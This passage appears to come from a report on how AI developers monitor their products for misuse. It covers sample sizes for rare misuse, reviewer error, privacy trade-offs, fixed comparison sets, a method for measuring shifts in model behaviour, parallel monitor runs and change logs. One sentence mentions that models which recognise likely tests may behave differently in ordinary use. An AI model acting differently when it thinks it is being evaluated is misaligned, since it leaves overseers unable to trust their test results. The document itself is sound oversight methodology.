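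The sample is 25,000 conversations so that the developer can tell 5 expected cases from 15. If the developer treats ten or more cases as an alarm, chance alone will trigger it about 3% of the time, and a real halving of detection will trigger it about 93% of the time. With 5,000 conversations, the expected numbers would be 1 and 3, which are too close to distinguish reliably.

To estimate a rare behaviour directly from a simple random sample, a developer needs roughly

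n = 3.84 / (p·r²)

conversations, where *r* is the acceptable error as a fraction of *p* and the margin should hold 95% of the time. For misuse at 0.1%, getting within half of the true figure takes about 15,400 conversations and getting within a fifth takes 96,000. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, even the looser standard takes 15 million. Random reading can't measure misuse that rare, so for the most dangerous kinds a developer has to rely on specific leads, such as those that Anthropic gets from Clio.

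Human error matters at this scale too. A reviewer who mistakes one harmless conversation in 1,000 for misuse would add 25 false cases to the 5 real ones. A second reviewer would catch most of these mistakes by reading only the about 30 conversations that the first one marked.

Labelling 25,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person about five months. A large company could afford that, but hardly every week. A developer can reduce the work by combining a small set of human labels with a model's labels, as in prediction-powered monitoring, but the conversations that people label still have to be chosen at random.

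Privacy is a harder objection to answer than cost. Most unflagged conversations are harmless, and many are personal. A developer could review only conversations that people agree to share, but people with something to hide are unlikely to agree, so the sample would probably miss the cases the developer is looking for. Removing names and limiting access to a few reviewers seems a better compromise, although it would not satisfy everyone.

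### Fixed tests, parallel monitors and a change log

A fixed comparison set helps separate changes in the monitor from changes in use. The developer keeps a set of conversations that people have already labelled, and runs the monitor on it before and after every update. If the monitor flags 60 of them one week and 90 the next, a change in use can't be the cause, because the conversations are the same.

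The same idea works for the model being monitored. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) proposes giving a model the same task many times, each time without earlier context, and recording how often it gives each kind of answer. The paper measures change by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new shares and halving the total. Suppose a model used to refuse a borderline request 70% of the time, give partial help 20% and give full help 10%. After an update, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The change is (20 + 0 + 20)/2 = 20 percentage points. The method needs only the model's answers, so customers and outside researchers can use it too.

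Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that rare answers may never appear in a limited number of runs. A fixed set of test conversations also becomes outdated as use changes, so a monitor can pass it every week and still miss a kind of misuse that didn't exist when the developer chose the conversations. Models that can recognise likely tests may also behave differently in ordinary use. The developer should therefore keep the original set for comparison, add a new one from time to time, and record the new set's results separately.

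When a developer replaces a monitor, the old and new versions should run side by side on live conversations for a while. Suppose that, out of a million conversations, the old monitor flags 5,795 and the new one flags 9,000, with 5,000 flagged by both. Reviewers then read samples of the conversations that only one monitor flagged. If they find misuse in 4% of the 4,000 that only the new monitor flagged and in 5% of the 795 that only the old one flagged, the new monitor catches 160 cases that the old one missed and misses about 40 that the old one caught. Per million conversations, it finds about 120 more cases of misuse but raises about 3,100 more false flags.

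With those figures, the developer can join the two series without mistaking the jump from 5,795 to 9,000 for a rise in misuse. The version being tested should record its flags without acting on them, because blocking a request changes what the user does next. Misuse that both versions miss will not appear in the comparison.

A dated log of changes makes all of this easier. It should cover new features, prices, countries and model versions, as well as every change to the monitor's instructions, thresholds and length limits. It should also record changes in the unit of counting. For instance, OpenAI plans to move most of its cybersecurity checks from whole accounts to single requests, which could suddenly change the number of flags.

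Small changes need an entry as well. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and gave too little detail about the changes in the release notes. A developer should also avoid changing the product and the monitor in the same week. If an urgent threat makes that impossible, the developer can keep the old monitor running silently on a random share of conversations and give some users the new feature slightly later.
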